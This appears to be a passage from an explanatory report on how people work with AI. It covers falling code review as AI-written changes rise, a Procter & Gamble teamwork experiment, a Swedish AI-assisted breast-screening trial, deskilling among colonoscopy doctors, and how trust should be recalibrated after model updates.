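Output therefore doubled, though not all of the increase came from AI. He et al. compared developers with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and estimated that AI had multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

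The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes with no human reviewer rose from about 11% in early 2025 to about 32% a year later, and the number of such changes grew about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that reverts miss many defects and do not measure how easy the code will be to maintain. The revert rate can also stay the same while quality falls, because developers only revert faults that somebody notices. Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes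 used to be faulty and developers reverted 20 of them. If 100 of 2,000 changes are now faulty and developers revert 40, the revert rate is still 2%, although the share of faulty changes has risen from 3% to 5%.

Less review also makes it harder for a team to learn how good its AI is, because reviewers learn what the AI gets wrong by finding mistakes in its code. If an AI tool does the reviewing, people learn less, and the tool may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

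The trend goes beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with notable AI projects. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI and 46% for changes made without it, so people were giving all code less attention. Changes made with AI were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. He and colleagues found no such gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month, which suggests that who uses AI, and when, may explain part of the gap.

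### An AI in place of a colleague

In software, AI has left colleagues with more of one another's work to check. In other jobs, people might use it instead of a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a working day developing a product idea for a real problem in their own part of the business, knowing that managers would see the best proposals.

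People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it, according to the published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which covers 791 people. AI's effect on individuals was moderate, at 0.37 standard deviations in the earlier analysis of 776 people, according to Orrell's *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI*.

The researchers also measured two other things that companies expect from teamwork, a mix of expertise and the social side of working together. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. People with AI proposed a balance of the two, whatever their background. The researchers judged the social side by people's reported emotions, and those who used AI reported feeling more positive and less negative than those who worked alone without it.

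These outcomes are reasons for having a team, but they do not show how well a person and an AI work together. The three main measures do not cover whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, or whether they and the AI anticipated each other. The experiment also had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. The researchers found that AI mainly improved the ideas people started from, and that human judgment was still useful for choosing among them.

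Participants did real work, but one day is too short to show whether people who stop consulting each other lose track of who knows what. Procter & Gamble employed four of the eleven authors and gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, though independent evaluators scored the proposals.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

Breast screening provides far stronger evidence about AI in everyday work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. In half of the screenings, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. The radiologists could see the AI's scores as they read.

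Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%.

The percentages are shares of all the cancers found at screening or before the next one. A hospital can calculate them only after waiting to see which women develop symptoms between screenings. These later cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two groups were the same size and the one without AI had 100 cancers, about 74 would be found at screening and 26 afterwards. The trial's figures imply about 95 and 23 in the AI group. That is about 21 more cancers found at screening, but only about three fewer afterwards. Some of the remaining 18 or so were probably cancers that ordinary reading would have caught at a later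 screening, and finding those earlier can still help the woman. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed her.

The result fits Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that people and AI do better when they divide the work. But the radiologists also saw the AI's scores, so the trial cannot separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the AI's advice. It also compared two ways of running a screening service without testing the AI alone, so it cannot show whether there was synergy.

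When a rule divides the work between people and AI, calibrating trust becomes partly a job for whoever sets the rule. In the trial, the hospital chose a cut-off in advance for which AI scores were low enough to need only one reader, so radiologists did not have to decide this for each scan. Whoever sets the cut-off can use the records of thousands of women instead of one reader's experience.

### Skill and the ability to judge an AI

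Even when AI improves results, the people who use it may get worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool and then did colonoscopies with or without it, depending on the date. They compared only the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

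The comparison covered 1,443 patients, and the drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Because the comparison was observational, a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching the whole screen because they had come to expect a marker. These two problems need different remedies, since a person can recover a habit much faster than a skill.

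Losing skill through long-term reliance on an AI would make it harder for a person to judge the AI. Suppose a radiologist reads 70 of 100 scans correctly and the AI reads 80 correctly, and on ten scans only she is right. After a year of relying on the AI, she reads 64 correctly, because she now misreads four of those ten and two that the AI also gets right. The best score the pair could reach, if she always picked the right reading when either had it, has dropped from 90 to 86. On the four scans, she no longer has a correct reading to compare with the AI's wrong one.

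She may not notice the loss. If each scan needs only a yes or no, she and the AI now agree on 72 scans instead of 70, and she may take this as a sign that both are doing well. Her results with the AI also hide the loss, because she can accept the AI's answer on the two scans it still reads correctly.

In their literature review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) describe how delegating work gradually weakens people's ability to evaluate a situation and to step in when a system fails. They add that people are poor judges of the limits of their own expertise. The loss of skill can become a loop like the ones in Lee and See's model. As a radiologist's skill declines, it becomes right for her to rely more on the AI for each scan, so she gets even less practice.

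Losing a skill matters less when the AI is far better than the person and always available. Few people worry that they can no longer do long division, for example. But someone has to notice when the AI gets worse, and that is hard for a person who has lost the skill.

### Trust after a model update

During the period He and colleagues studied, Anthropic released three models that the company's programmers could use, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. What a programmer had learned about one model's mistakes might not apply to the next one, released two or three months later.

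Experience can even hide the change. Suppose a programmer has used an agent for 500 tasks and found it right on 90%. After an update, it is right on only 70%. Fifty tasks later, its overall accuracy across all her tasks is still 88%. A newcomer who had seen only those 50 tasks would trust the new version about the right amount. Guo and Yang's formula can hide the change in the same way.

Knowledge of how an AI handles rare cases is the hardest to rebuild after the AI changes. If a radiologist sees a certain unusual kind of scan once a week and the AI changes every three months, she sees about 13 such scans with each version. An AI that is right on 90% of them would get all 13 right about a quarter of the time, so she would learn little about its accuracy even from a perfect run. Users may be unable to achieve high functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, for rare cases because they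 have too little time to learn.

There is some evidence that people's trust does not closely follow model releases. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that users let Claude Code work without stopping nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. If users had judged each new model afresh, the length of these stretches might have jumped with each release. But these figures average over a fast-growing group of users who may have switched models at different times, so they are weak evidence about any one person.

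Researchers have the same difficulty. He et al. could not tell how much each release had contributed to output, because the logs did not record which model a programmer was using and everybody was using AI more each month. When they added a made-up release dated August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A trial can also take so long that the system it tested is out of date by the time the results appear. The Swedish trial is good evidence about the version the radiologists used, but a hospital that installs a later version has to assume that it is at least as good.

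A clinic can reduce this uncertainty by testing each version itself. It could keep 200 old scans whose correct reading is known from biopsies or later screenings, run every new version on them, and tell its radiologists which kinds of scan the AI now reads better or worse. If the radiologists read a few of the same scans without the AI each year, the clinic would also learn whether their skill was declining. The test would still miss changes on kinds of scan not in the old set, such as those from a new scanner. For those, the clinic would depend on radiologists who can read the scans without the AI.
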